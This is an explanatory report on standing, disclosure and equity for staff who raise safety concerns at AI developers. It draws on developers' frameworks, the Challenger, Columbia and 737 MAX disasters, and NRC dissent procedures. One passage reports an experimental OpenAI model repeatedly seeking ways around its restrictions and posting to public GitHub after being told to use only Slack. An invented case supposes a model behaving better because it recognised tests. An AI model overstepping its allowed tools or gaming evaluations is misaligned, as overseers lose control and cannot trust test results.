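# Protecting staff who raise safety concerns at AI developers: standing in decisions, disclosure and equity

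## What internal safety dissent is and where it meets a developer's decisions

Internal safety dissent is when an employee says they disagree, on safety grounds, with something their employer does or plans. Frontier AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose models. A dissenter at one of these companies might be an engineer who says a test was too easy, or a researcher who says the company should not release a finished model at all.

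Staff at AI developers often learn of a danger before anyone outside can. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) points out that the most advanced systems exist first inside the companies that build them, and some may never be released. These staff depend on the company for their jobs, for the information they need to support an objection, and often for shares that make up much of their wealth. What an objection can achieve depends first on how the company makes decisions.

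### From test results to a decision

A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules on which risks it tests for and what it must do before it trains or releases a model. Anthropic published the first in 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic differ a lot in their details, but both follow the same basic steps: staff test the model, the results go through a safety review, executives decide, and the board oversees the executives.

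The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out the decision process. Testers run evaluations to estimate whether a model has become dangerously capable, for instance at helping someone make a biological weapon, and write up the results in a Capabilities Report. A separate Safeguards Report describes the planned protections and the risk that would remain. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reads both reports and can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the protections too weak and propose other conditions. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then makes the final decision. Leadership appoints the group's members and chair and can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". A board committee can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different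 course.

OpenAI has been rewriting that document since August 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The main bodies seem to still be in place so far, because OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, still includes the advisory group in reviews and the board committee in oversight.

Anthropic builds its process around Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months, with separate analyses for some new models in between. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in-house experts draft the report and the company asks other staff for feedback on weak methods and gaps in the analysis. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development or deployment.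 They then send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects a majority of the directors. The board and the trust must approve the decision beforehand only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk that other developers already create.

The feedback step matters most for a dissenter, because a colleague's written criticism is sent with the report to the people who decide and then to the people who oversee them. This comes close to standing, which is a recognised right to have an objection recorded, considered and answered by those who decide, whether or not they accept it. It falls short because the policy doesn't guarantee the critic an answer. Under OpenAI's framework, employees can request a summary of the test results and of the advisory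 group's recommendation, with limits for sensitive material. They can also raise concerns about violations of the framework or how the company carries it out. No step in the framework requires an ordinary employee's disagreement to reach the chief executive.

### Where an employee can object

**Training.** An employee can object before a training run starts or during it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. Such documentation gives an employee with doubts something specific to dispute, such as an assumption about containment or a missing test. Companies do interrupt training, so an objection halfway through a run is not necessarily too late. OpenAI's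 *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a two-week pause in August 2026 in reinforcement learning on models meant for deployment, and a larger planned run that stayed on hold while staff gathered evidence from smaller ones.

**Internal use.** Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. In April 2025 they wrote that governance of internal deployment appeared to be absent, and they proposed a dedicated team and an oversight board for it. OpenAI now treats internal deployment as a separate stage that a model may enter only after a safety review.

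Employees use the model at this stage and may see things that the tests missed. In July 2026 OpenAI paused internal use of an experimental model that kept looking for ways around its restrictions. NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?* reports that the model once posted to public repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub after OpenAI staff had told it to use only the messaging tool Slack. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and resumed limited use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, lists escalation by employees among the ways the company detects such incidents. But a procedure for handling incidents covers only reports that a model misbehaved, not the argument that the company should never have switched it on, which is harder for an employee to make.

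Release decisions involve the most paperwork. An employee can argue that the tests underestimated the model, that the safeguards are weaker than reported, or that the remaining risk is too high even if every number is right. Under its governance framework, OpenAI records why it considers the risk acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. An employee who sees one of those conditions occur has grounds to reopen the decision after release.

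All of this assumes that someone produces honest test results and that someone can act on them. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The dispute matters to dissent because testers are best placed to object early, and a reorganisation can change whom they report to and what they see.

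It is harder to tell who has the power to act than developers' frameworks suggest. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs a generic frontier laboratory from public documents and finds that published frameworks can leave responsibilities that nobody outside can verify. *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (Help Net Security, 2026) gives examples. The public record names a role that can approve temporary use of a model before an audit is complete, but it doesn't name a role that would withdraw the model, or say who can pause or restrict one. Someone inside may well have these responsibilities, but an employee with an urgent objection would still need to know who.

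*Who Can Say No?* (2026) makes the same point by separating the power to stop a system from the power to recommend a stop. Its model is the rocket launch, where controllers at every station answer in turn and one "no-go" holds the launch. The comparison only partly fits. A launch controller is responsible for one system, usually judges it against limits that engineers set in advance, and often delays the launch by only days. An AI researcher who objects to a release may be judging the whole model and its effects on the world, with no agreed limit to apply.

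### Dissent, whistleblowing, leaking and resignation

Most dissent is a comment on a draft, a memo to a manager or a refusal to sign off. Whistleblowing means reporting wrongdoing or danger, inside or outside the organisation, to someone able to act on it. The legal protections are narrower. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines them as safeguards against retaliation for people who report misconduct, illegal activity, fraud or other wrongdoing. Retaliation is any harm an employer does to someone because of a report or objection, from dismissal to exclusion from meetings.

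Leaking is the release of confidential information without permission, typically to a journalist or the public. It can overlap with whistleblowing, since a leaker may have found a real danger and may reach someone who can act on it. The difference depends largely on who receives the information and how. An engineer who sends test results to a regulator through a legally recognised channel is in a very different position from one who posts them online. Disclosure to independent safety evaluators, which examine a developer's models or practices, falls in between, and was at issue in OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026.

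Resignation ends the employment, with or without a message. Many people leave quietly, but Jacob Coxon issued a public warning when he left Anthropic in September 2026.

The economist Albert Hirschman supplied the standard vocabulary for these choices in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When an organisation gets worse, its members can leave (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). Exit is simple and needs no one's permission, but management learns little from it about what went wrong. Management can learn more from voice, but voice takes more effort and can be ignored. Loyalty keeps people from leaving at the first disappointment, which gives voice time to work.

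Voice has more force when exit is possible, because managers listen harder to people they might lose. But the members who care most about quality may be the first to go, leaving fewer people to complain. Hirschman saw the opposite danger in the United States government during the Vietnam War. Officials with doubts stayed and became licensed dissenters, whose colleagues heard them out, knew in advance what they would say, and discounted it.

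Staff at AI developers should be well placed to raise concerns, because they are hard to replace. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an early 2025 commentary by a venture capitalist, argues that scarce technical staff hold unusual power over their employers. It cites OpenAI in 2023, where employees threatened to quit together and got their dismissed chief executive back. That episode is evidence of what nearly a whole staff can do when it agrees, but much weaker evidence of what one researcher can do about a safety concern that colleagues do not share. The commentary concedes that perhaps no single employee can stop a release, and that when people resign because they lack influence, others take their places.

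### Three test cases

The following cases are invented, but each describes a position in which an employee of a frontier developer could plausibly end up.

**Case A: the skipped test.** The company's safety framework requires a particular test before release. With the launch date close, managers release the model without running the test, and an engineer on the testing team knows they skipped it.

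**Case B: the false statement.** A regulator asks how the company monitors the models its own staff use. The company replies that monitoring covers all internal use. An employee who works on the monitoring system knows that this is false and that the people who wrote the reply knew it too.

**Case C** is a disagreement about the judgement of risk. Staff ran every test, the safety reviewers did their work, the results fell within the limits, and the chief executive approved release. Nobody lied or broke a rule. A researcher who has read the same results suspects that the model behaved better because it recognised the tests, and judges the risk of release too high.

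In case A, anyone can compare the event with a written rule. Real breaches can be smaller and messier. Anthropic (2026) includes an October 2024 account of the company's shortfalls on the web page that tracks its policy. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Other shortfalls depended partly on ambiguous wording. The company judged the risk minimal in every instance. An employee might have disagreed about how much these lapses mattered, but could have argued from the written policy. The employee in case B has even firmer grounds, a statement and the facts that contradict it.

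Case C is the hardest of the three because the researcher has neither. Anthropic's noncompliance channel takes reports of potential breaches of its policy, and this release breached nothing. OpenAI's wording is a little wider because it covers concerns about how the company implements its framework, but it is a poor fit for a complaint that the company followed the framework and still got the answer wrong. Whistleblower laws present a similar difficulty. Bommasani and colleagues note that existing protections tend to apply only when the disclosure concerns a qualifying topic and the person has followed the set reporting procedure.

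Examining the record more closely would not settle the matter either. Experts disagree on the probability of severe harm from AI, as the California report acknowledges. The researcher may be wrong, and colleagues who disagree may be just as well informed and sincere. A company might release very little if it stopped whenever one qualified person objected, but if it never stopped for such an objection, it would be relying entirely on its tests and on the judgement of a few executives with a commercial interest in the answer.

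Case C is also likely to become more common. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than the company would like. Anthropic's policy has also loosened. The first version committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next capability level. The current version makes recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow alone, and has two executives decide whether each risk assessment is adequate. The reasons for the change include the worry that a careful developer's pause would let careless ones take the lead. As a result, a release that would once have broken a rule may now be a judgement call, and an employee's objection to it would fall under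 case C instead of case A.

### Contracts and shares

These employees have all signed contracts. A confidentiality agreement is a promise not to share the company's non-public information, which usually includes the evidence for a safety concern. A non-disparagement clause forbids the person to criticise the company, even without revealing a secret.

Pay also ties employees to the company. Employees earn shares or similar units on a vesting schedule, commonly over four years, and those who leave early normally lose whatever has not vested. Shares in a private company have no open market, so staff often wait for a tender offer, an organised sale in which they may sell some of their holdings. If the company lists on a stock exchange through an initial public offering (IPO), a lock-up usually stops staff from selling for a further period, often about six months. An employee can therefore hold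 valuable shares for years while the company controls when, and sometimes whether, they can be sold.

The engineer in case A, the employee in case B and the researcher in case C would each want to know, before speaking up, who in the company must listen, whom else they may tell, and what they stand to lose by doing so.

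## How engineers' warnings failed before the Challenger, Columbia and 737 MAX disasters

Three aerospace disasters left unusually full records of how safety objections can fail inside an organisation. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986 and the shuttle Columbia in February 2003. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019. Official investigators collected the memos, charts and emails and questioned many of the people who wrote them. In each case someone inside had seen part of the danger beforehand. The objections failed for different reasons, only one of which was managers' refusal to listen.

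### The night before Challenger

Morton Thiokol, a NASA contractor, built the shuttle's two booster rockets in segments. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint between segments against the hot gas inside. If both rings failed, the crew would probably die. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) describes how NASA decided to launch on 28 January 1986 after Thiokol's engineers recommended against it.

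On the afternoon of 27 January the engineers, in Utah, learned that the temperature at the Florida launch site might fall to 18°F (−8°C) overnight. They worried that cold, stiff rubber would not move into place in the fraction of a second after ignition. At about 8:45 that evening they joined a teleconference with the managers already in Florida and staff from NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, presented the engineers' conclusion that the shuttle should not launch with the O-rings below 53°F (12°C), the coldest they had been on any earlier flight. On that flight, in January 1985, hot gas had got past the primary ring in two joints and left black soot behind it.

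The NASA managers objected. George Hardy, a deputy director at Marshall, said he was appalled, but said he would not recommend launching against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, argued that the data did not support the limit. He also complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one. When someone asked the engineer Roger Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. Joseph Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, at first backed the engineers, then asked for five minutes off the call.

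The private caucus lasted about half an hour. Jerald Mason, the senior vice president, opened it by saying they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing against launching. Thompson sketched the joint on a pad in front of the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. By Boisjoly's account, both stopped when they saw they were not persuading the managers, and no engineer in the room spoke in favour of launching. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The four senior managers agreed to launch, and at about 11 pm Kilminster read out the new recommendation. When Stanley Reinartz, a Marshall manager, asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, nobody answered.

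The participants disagreed about how hard NASA pushed. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, told the Rogers Commission that NASA had directed the company to reassess its data. Mulloy denied this and said Thiokol itself had asked for the break. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position at Marshall's urging, against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer.

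The reversal also depended on a change in the burden of proof. Before a normal launch, the contractor had to show NASA that its hardware was ready to fly. Boisjoly testified that on this call the engineers had to prove beyond doubt that the launch was unsafe. Lund agreed, and said he had realised it only days later: "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work." Nobody had flown the shuttle with O-rings colder than 53 degrees. Under the usual rule, that gap in the data was a reason to wait, but it weakened the engineers' argument once they had to prove danger.

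Not everyone on the call noticed such a change. Robison, Hoeker and Young (2002), writing with Boisjoly, quote another Thiokol engineer who thought the call was very much like an ordinary readiness review. But they find it hard to see how NASA could have considered the shuttle ready unless it assumed a flight would succeed until someone showed it would fail.

The objection then stopped one level below the people who decided on the launch, shuttle programme manager Arnold Aldrich and NASA's head of space flight, Jesse Moore. Reinartz chose not to tell them. Mulloy spoke to Aldrich by telephone at about 11:30 that night about the ships that would recover the boosters, but didn't mention the O-rings because he thought managers at his own level had settled the matter. Gene Thomas, the launch director, later testified that he would not have launched had he known. He said this with hindsight, but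 the Rogers Commission also judged a launch highly unlikely if the decision-makers had known all the facts. Challenger lifted off at 11:38 the next morning and broke up 73 seconds later, killing all seven people aboard.

### What the O-ring numbers showed

Thiokol's engineers were right about the danger of cold before the Challenger launch, but they had trouble showing it. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says* reports that NASA officials defended themselves by saying the engineers' data "didn't hold together". The criticism had some merit, because Thiokol's case relied heavily on one flight at 53 degrees. Gas had also got past a primary O-ring on an October 1985 flight, when the joint was at 75 degrees, so NASA officials argued that temperature did not explain the leaks.

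Boisjoly replied that the two leaks looked very different. The soot from the cold flight was jet black and covered arcs of 80 and 110 degrees around the two joints. Robison and colleagues report that the soot from the warm flight was light grey and covered 30 to 40 degrees. In a laboratory test in early 1985, Thompson had also squeezed O-rings between two plates and then moved the plates slightly apart. At 100°F the rubber kept contact, at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. However, the seals had held in four ground firings at 47 to 50°F.

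The record of earlier flights could have helped to settle this. *The Flight of the Space Shuttle Challenger* (Simonoff, 1999) lists the 23 flights for which inspectors could examine the boosters; the boosters from one other flight were lost at sea. Each flight had six primary O-rings in the relevant joints, and on seven flights at least one of the six was damaged.

| Temperature | Flights with O-ring damage | Flights without damage |
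|---|---|---|
| 53–63°F | 4 | 0 |
| 66–69°F | 0 | 6 |
| 70–73°F | 2 | 4 |
| 75–81°F | 1 | 6 |

Someone who looks only at the damaged flights sees little pattern. The two worst, with two damaged rings each, were at opposite ends of the range, at 53 and 75 degrees. The undamaged flights change the picture. All four flights at 63 degrees or below had damage, compared with three of the 19 at 66 or above. (The Rogers Commission gives three out of twenty, apparently because it counts the flight whose boosters sank.)

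If temperature made no difference, the probability that the four coldest of the 23 flights would all be among the seven with damage is about 1 in 250. There are 8,855 ways to pick four flights out of 23, but only 35 ways to pick all four from the damaged seven. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the cutoff between cold and warm was chosen after the results were known, but the evidence is still far stronger than a comparison of two flights.

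Simonoff also fits a logistic regression, a standard way of estimating how the odds of an event change with another quantity. If p is the probability that a given ring suffers damage at a temperature of T degrees Fahrenheit, the fitted equation is:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = 5.085 − 0.1156 × T

Each extra degree of warmth cuts the odds of damage by about 11%. The equation gives a probability of damage, p, of roughly 0.03 at 75 degrees, 0.26 at 53, and 0.82 at 31, the launch temperature these analyses use. Simonoff's own forecast for 31 degrees, which leaves out the unusual flight at 75 degrees, is 0.96. Both forecasts extrapolate to 22 degrees below the coldest previous flight, so their exact values mean little.

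Damage to one O-ring does not destroy a shuttle, and seven flights had returned with damaged rings. In a 1989 reanalysis, Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley estimated the probability of a catastrophic joint failure as at least 13% at 31°F, and about 2% if NASA had waited for 60°F. NASA had little interest in this kind of calculation. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes the agency's former head of reliability, Will Willoughby, as saying, "Statistics don't count for anything."

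Sources disagree about which numbers people saw that night. According to the 1989 paper's introduction, which Cherry reprints in *Challenger*, a plot of only the damaged flights played an important part in the discussion. Simonoff writes that two Thiokol employees produced the damage-only table afterwards to illustrate the reasoning, and that the charts Thiokol faxed to NASA were even less informative.

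Edward Tufte, a writer on the display of data, blamed the engineers for this. He argued in *Visual Explanations* (1997) that a proper plot of all the flights would have stopped the launch. Robison and colleagues reply that the engineers had tried to get the temperatures of all the earlier flights but did not have them. They add that Tufte's plot scores every kind of damage, whereas the engineers feared that a cold ring would fail to seal at all. Boisjoly was one of the engineers Tufte blamed, so he had an obvious interest in this reply. But if it is right, the engineers lacked the data to draw Tufte's plot that evening. An employee can be right about a danger and still have poor evidence when the decision is made, sometimes because the organisation never collected the data or passed it on.

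### Columbia: three requests for pictures

On 16 January 2003, just over a minute after launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank and hit the left wing. Nobody noticed until a routine review of launch photographs the next day, according to NASA (2013), and the photographs did not show how badly the wing was damaged. The shuttle would be in orbit for another two weeks, so there was time to ask the military to photograph it from the ground or from a satellite. NASA staff tried to arrange this three times. The official inquiry also counted at least eight "missed opportunities" to discover the damage, in a list reproduced by Spaceflight Now.

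Bob Page, who led the group that reviewed the photographs, made the first request for images on 17 January. He asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager with the security clearance and experience to arrange them. Hale agreed to explore it, but he didn't approach the Defense Department until 22 January. By then a manager at a contractor had telephoned Lambert Austin, a manager at NASA's Johnson Space Center, with a second request on behalf of engineers who were assessing the debris strike. Austin also contacted the Defense Department.

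Neither approach had gone through the official route. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, heard that someone wanted images and asked around to find out who needed them, but she did not ask the debris team, which had wanted them. Nobody she asked claimed a formal requirement, so she ended the effort that same day.

The third request came from Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who helped lead the debris team. On 21 January he emailed a manager in his engineering department to ask whether they could beg for outside help. This sent the request up through engineering instead of to the mission managers. The next day he learned that the shuttle programme would not ask for images. Rocha then drafted an email that called the decision wrong and close to irresponsible, and cited the NASA posters that told staff to say so if something wasn't safe. He showed the draft to a colleague but never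 sent it, later explaining that he had not wanted to jump the chain of command.

Wald and Schwartz (2003), in *Shuttle Inquiry Uncovers Flaws in Communication*, reported that the mission team's leader, Ham, had known nothing of the three requests. According to the final inquiry report, however, she knew of a request but not who had made it. Wald and Schwartz also wrote that a senior NASA headquarters official turned down an offer of help from an Air Force surveillance agency, though Furniss identifies the agency as the National Imagery and Mapping Agency.

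The debris team was in much the same position as Thiokol's engineers. They understood that they had to show a "mandatory" need for images, but they needed the images to show how serious the damage was. *Decision Making at NASA*, a chapter of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's 2003 report, calls this another reversal of the burden of proof.

Their other evidence was poor because it came from a computer model calibrated on pieces of debris hundreds of times smaller than the foam that hit Columbia. The model predicted deep damage to the heat-resistant tiles, but the team discounted the result because the model usually overestimated damage. Some engineers also doubted at first that such light foam could do much harm, according to CBS News.

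Columbia broke up on 1 February as it re-entered the atmosphere, killing its crew of seven. That July, investigators fired a similar piece of foam at a wing panel, making a hole about 16 inches (40 cm) across. Harold Gehman, the Board's chairman, said during the inquiry that it was unclear whether even the best spy satellites would have shown the damage. A NASA study for the Board later found that another shuttle, Atlantis, might have been able to rescue the crew if managers had learned of the hole early in the flight.

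### The 737 MAX and engineers with two masters

The problem with the 737 MAX began with who employed the people responsible for checking its safety. The aircraft's new software, MCAS, could push the nose down automatically and relied on a single sensor at a time. On both flights that crashed, the sensor gave false readings and the software repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control. The crashes killed 346 people. The US House transportation committee published its final report on the aircraft in September 2020.

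The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, has never had enough staff to check every part of every aircraft, and the law lets it delegate much of the work. At Boeing, engineers called authorised representatives review designs and tests and certify on the FAA's behalf that they meet the rules. Boeing pays these engineers and decides their promotions. Many of them used to deal directly with a counterpart at the FAA, but under the system Boeing adopted in 2009, the company selects the representatives and they report to its managers. Delegation has advantages, since these engineers know the aircraft far better than an outsider could. But a representative who finds a problem may have to tell the regulator something that will cost their employer money or delay its work.

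The House committee found that authorised representatives, Boeing employees who act on the FAA's behalf, had sometimes failed to pass safety concerns to the agency. In 2013 Boeing staff discussed how to avoid presenting MCAS, the 737 MAX's flight-control software, as a new function, a label that might have led to closer review and more pilot training. An authorised representative agreed with the approach. By then, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and had judged the result catastrophic. Neither Boeing nor the representatives who knew of this finding gave it to the FAA. In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked colleagues by email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing kept the single-sensor design.

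The committee also obtained an internal survey from November 2016, when certification of the MAX was well under way. The FAA relied on authorised representatives to speak up, but 39% of those who responded said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% were worried about the consequences if they reported it. The survey recorded perceptions and doesn't show that anyone approved an unsafe part.

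Curtis Ewbank, an engineer who had worked on the MAX's flight deck, made the best-known internal complaint. He wrote that managers had rejected a backup system for checking airspeed, which Boeing already used on the 787, because of its cost and the extra pilot training it might require. He also said that staff feared retaliation. Boeing responded that it offers employees several channels for raising concerns and has rigorous processes for considering them.

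Ewbank filed this complaint in 2019, after the second crash, although people often cite it as an ignored warning. The backup he had proposed years earlier concerned a different system from MCAS, and he acknowledged that nobody could say for certain that it would have prevented the accidents. The complaint is better evidence of how one engineer thought Boeing weighed safety against cost than of a chance to stop the crashes.

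### Suppression or slow acceptance

After years studying the Challenger records, the sociologist Diane Vaughan described a process she called the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). A group sees a result its design did not allow for, studies it, decides it is tolerable, and then treats it as normal. The next, slightly worse result then looks like a small step, and nobody has to break a rule or hide anything. Her account differs from the popular version of these disasters, in which engineers knew the truth and managers silenced them to keep to a schedule.

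According to the Rogers Commission report, the designers of the shuttle's boosters expected no hot gas to touch the O-rings. After the second shuttle flight, inspectors found that gas had burned 0.053 inches into one. Laboratory tests then showed that a ring could lose 0.095 inches and still seal, and later tests raised the figure to 0.125. Managers treated the difference between the actual damage and these limits as a safety margin. In February 1985 Thiokol, which made the boosters, called the condition "not desirable but … acceptable". Inspectors then found that a primary ring on an April flight had lost 0.171 inches and had never sealed. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's booster manager, imposed a launch constraint, which was supposed to ground the shuttle until the problem was resolved, but he waived it for every flight that followed.

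The later dissenters had also taken part in this. In December 1985 McDonald asked NASA to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although Thiokol had not yet fixed it. The engineer Brian Russell, who had written to McDonald proposing this, told the Commission he did so "because I was asked to do it." One of the charts Boisjoly presented on the eve of the launch explained why he had been comfortable with flights in normal temperatures. In August 1985 managers from Thiokol and Marshall did brief officials at NASA headquarters in detail on the damage so far, and advised them that it was safe to keep flying. After its own inquiry in 1986, the House Committee on Science and Technology blamed years of poor technical decisions more than poor communication.

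There is also evidence of suppression. An engineer at Marshall wrote memos in 1978 and 1979 calling the joint design unacceptable, and the Commission found no reply. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned Lund in writing that a joint failure could cost lives. That October Robert Ebeling, another Thiokol engineer, opened a report on the struggling O-ring team with the word "HELP!" The night before the launch, managers overruled engineers who had plainly told them not to go ahead.

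Vaughan's account is the stronger explanation of the years before the launch, while the simpler story fits the final evening better.

NASA repeated the pattern with Columbia. Early in the shuttle programme, its engineers thought foam loss was dangerous because the heat-resistant tiles were so fragile that lightly pressing a thumbnail against them could leave a mark. But shuttles kept returning safely despite losing foam, and by 2003 managers treated the loss largely as a maintenance matter. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA had tolerated the problem without enough engineering justification and that the programme's safety staff had stayed silent. These findings support Vaughan's argument, but not independently, because she worked with the Board.

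The two explanations call for different remedies. Protecting people who give warnings helps if managers are suppressing those warnings. But if a whole group has slowly come to accept a danger, the potential dissenters have probably accepted it too, so protecting them does little. The organisation then needs limits that it set before the first bad result, or reviewers who were not part of the group while it came to accept the danger.

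### Warnings that came to nothing

All three cases are famous because disaster followed. Investigators searched for warnings after the disasters, and in a large engineering project they will usually find some. These cases are therefore weak evidence of how often such warnings are right.

Staff may have warned of most disasters even if few of their warnings were followed by one. Suppose staff object to 200 of an organisation's 1,000 risky decisions, and ten of the 1,000 end in disaster. If staff had objected to nine of those ten, an investigator would find ignored warnings before 90% of the disasters, but only nine of the 200 objections, or 4.5%, would have come before a disaster. A manager who faces a new objection needs to know how often objections come before a disaster, and organisations seldom keep the records to work this out.

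On the morning of the Challenger launch, executives from Rockwell, which built the orbiter, told NASA they could not assure that it was safe to fly because of ice on the launch pad. The Rogers Commission found their advice ambiguous and criticised NASA for again seeming to demand proof of danger, but it also found that the ice did not cause the accident. If the O-rings had held, there would have been no inquiry, and few people outside the programme would have heard about Rockwell's concern.

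But a safe outcome doesn't prove that a warning was wrong. Dalal and his colleagues estimated at least a 13% chance that the joints would fail, which leaves up to an 87% chance that they would hold. If they had held, Challenger would have come home and Boisjoly's objection would have looked like a false alarm. The objection would still have been sound, because a 13% chance of killing the crew is far too high when waiting for a warmer day would remove most of the risk. An objection should be judged by whether it was reasonable given what people knew at the time. This matters for the researcher in case C, whose company might release a dangerous model several times before anything went wrong.

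These cases therefore can't show how much weight a typical objection deserves, but they are much better evidence of how a sound one can go unheeded.

### Evidence, burden of proof, access and fear

In both shuttle cases, the engineers who raised concerns lacked the data to support them. Thiokol's engineers needed the full flight record before the Challenger launch, and Rocha's team needed photographs of Columbia. Their organisations could have supplied the flight record and at least asked for the photographs. An objector needs some way to obtain a missing test or document before the decision, as well as the right to speak.

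**The burden of proof** determines what happens when the evidence is incomplete. Thiokol's engineers could show that no shuttle had launched in such cold, and under NASA's usual rule that should have been enough to delay the launch. An organisation has to settle who bears the burden of proof in advance, because people under pressure to launch can shift it without noticing, as Lund did.

**Engineers also lacked access to the decision-makers.** Aldrich and Moore never got to consider Thiokol's objection, because Marshall's managers had already declared the matter closed. Ham heard about a request for images, but not the engineers' reasons for it. Hearing a summary from a manager who disagrees is much worse than hearing from the objector. NASA has since given its staff a formal way to take a dissent to higher levels.

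The evidence of **fear** is clearest at Boeing, where 29% of the representatives who answered the survey worried about reporting pressure put on them. Fear may also have played a part in Rocha's decision not to send his email, although he spoke of the chain of command rather than of punishment. Fear explains much less about Challenger. Boisjoly and Thompson argued openly against their senior managers until they had nothing more to add, and Boisjoly testified that he accepted management's right to decide. A rule against retaliation would have protected them afterwards, but it would not have brought their objection to Aldrich.

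## Formal dissent procedures at the US nuclear regulator and NASA

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian reactors, and the space agency NASA both give staff a formal way to object to a decision on safety grounds, though not to veto it. Their procedures provide most of what standing requires, because managers must record and consider an objection and usually have to answer it in writing.

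The NRC has two dissent procedures. Employees can use non-concurrence to object to a document while it is still a draft, and they can file a Differing Professional Opinion (DPO) once the agency has settled its position. Both procedures cover disagreements about technical judgement, so they would suit a dispute like case C, in which nobody broke a rule. Allegations of misconduct, as in case B, go to the NRC's inspector general.

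### Refusing to sign a document

Before the NRC issues a document such as an inspection report, it circulates the draft to the staff whose agreement it needs. Staff who disagree can non-concur, which means refusing to agree and attaching their reasons. Under the agency's directive on the process (NRC, 2020), the document's author, contributors and reviewers can non-concur, as can anyone else on the sign-off list. Other employees can ask to use the process, but contractors can't.

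Employees normally have to raise the matter informally first. If that fails, they fill in a form, usually within five business days of saying they intend to object. On the form, they give their reasons, the possible effect on the agency's work, and the alternatives they propose. They can also ask for a written answer. Their supervisor reads the form, can add comments, and can join the objection.

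The senior manager one level above the person due to sign the document normally oversees the review. This manager either appoints a coordinator, who should act neutrally, or takes on the role. If the employee wants a written answer, the coordinator and employee agree on a summary of the issues, and the coordinator writes an evaluation. The whole file then goes back to everyone on the sign-off list. Colleagues who have already signed can withdraw their agreement after reading it, so an objection can gain support before the decision is final.

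The document normally has to wait until the review ends. In rare cases its signer can go ahead sooner after consulting the director of the Office of Enforcement, which runs both dissent procedures. Under the directive, managers are to move deadlines where necessary and not hold the objector responsible for the delay. If the document goes to the commissioners who head the agency, the form goes with it. An employee who loses still has to carry out any work that follows from the decision.

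Employees can also ask to have their names taken off the sign-off list. This is easier but triggers no review. Their supervisor only has to tell the signer and the others on the list about the disagreement.

### Filing a Differing Professional Opinion

A differing professional opinion (DPO) challenges a position that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has already adopted. Under the agency's directive (NRC, 2023), almost any employee or contractor can file one. The filer explains what is wrong with the position, what could happen if the agency keeps it, and what the agency should do instead. They can also suggest members for the review panel. The agency doesn't accept anonymous DPOs, but a manager can submit one for an employee who doesn't want to be identified.

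The 2023 rules gave the programme's manager 10 business days to screen a DPO and 10 more to try to settle it informally. If that failed, the agency had another 10 to appoint a panel, normally of three people, including one from the filer's list. The chair usually comes from another office and cannot be the filer's supervisor or that supervisor's boss. As far as possible, the agency should also keep anyone who helped form the disputed position off the panel.

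The panel and the filer first agree on a written summary of the issues, which makes it harder for reviewers to answer a weaker objection than the one the filer made. The panel can examine records, interview staff and consult outside experts. It should ignore the filer's qualifications and motives. Under the 2023 rules, it had 75 business days to report.

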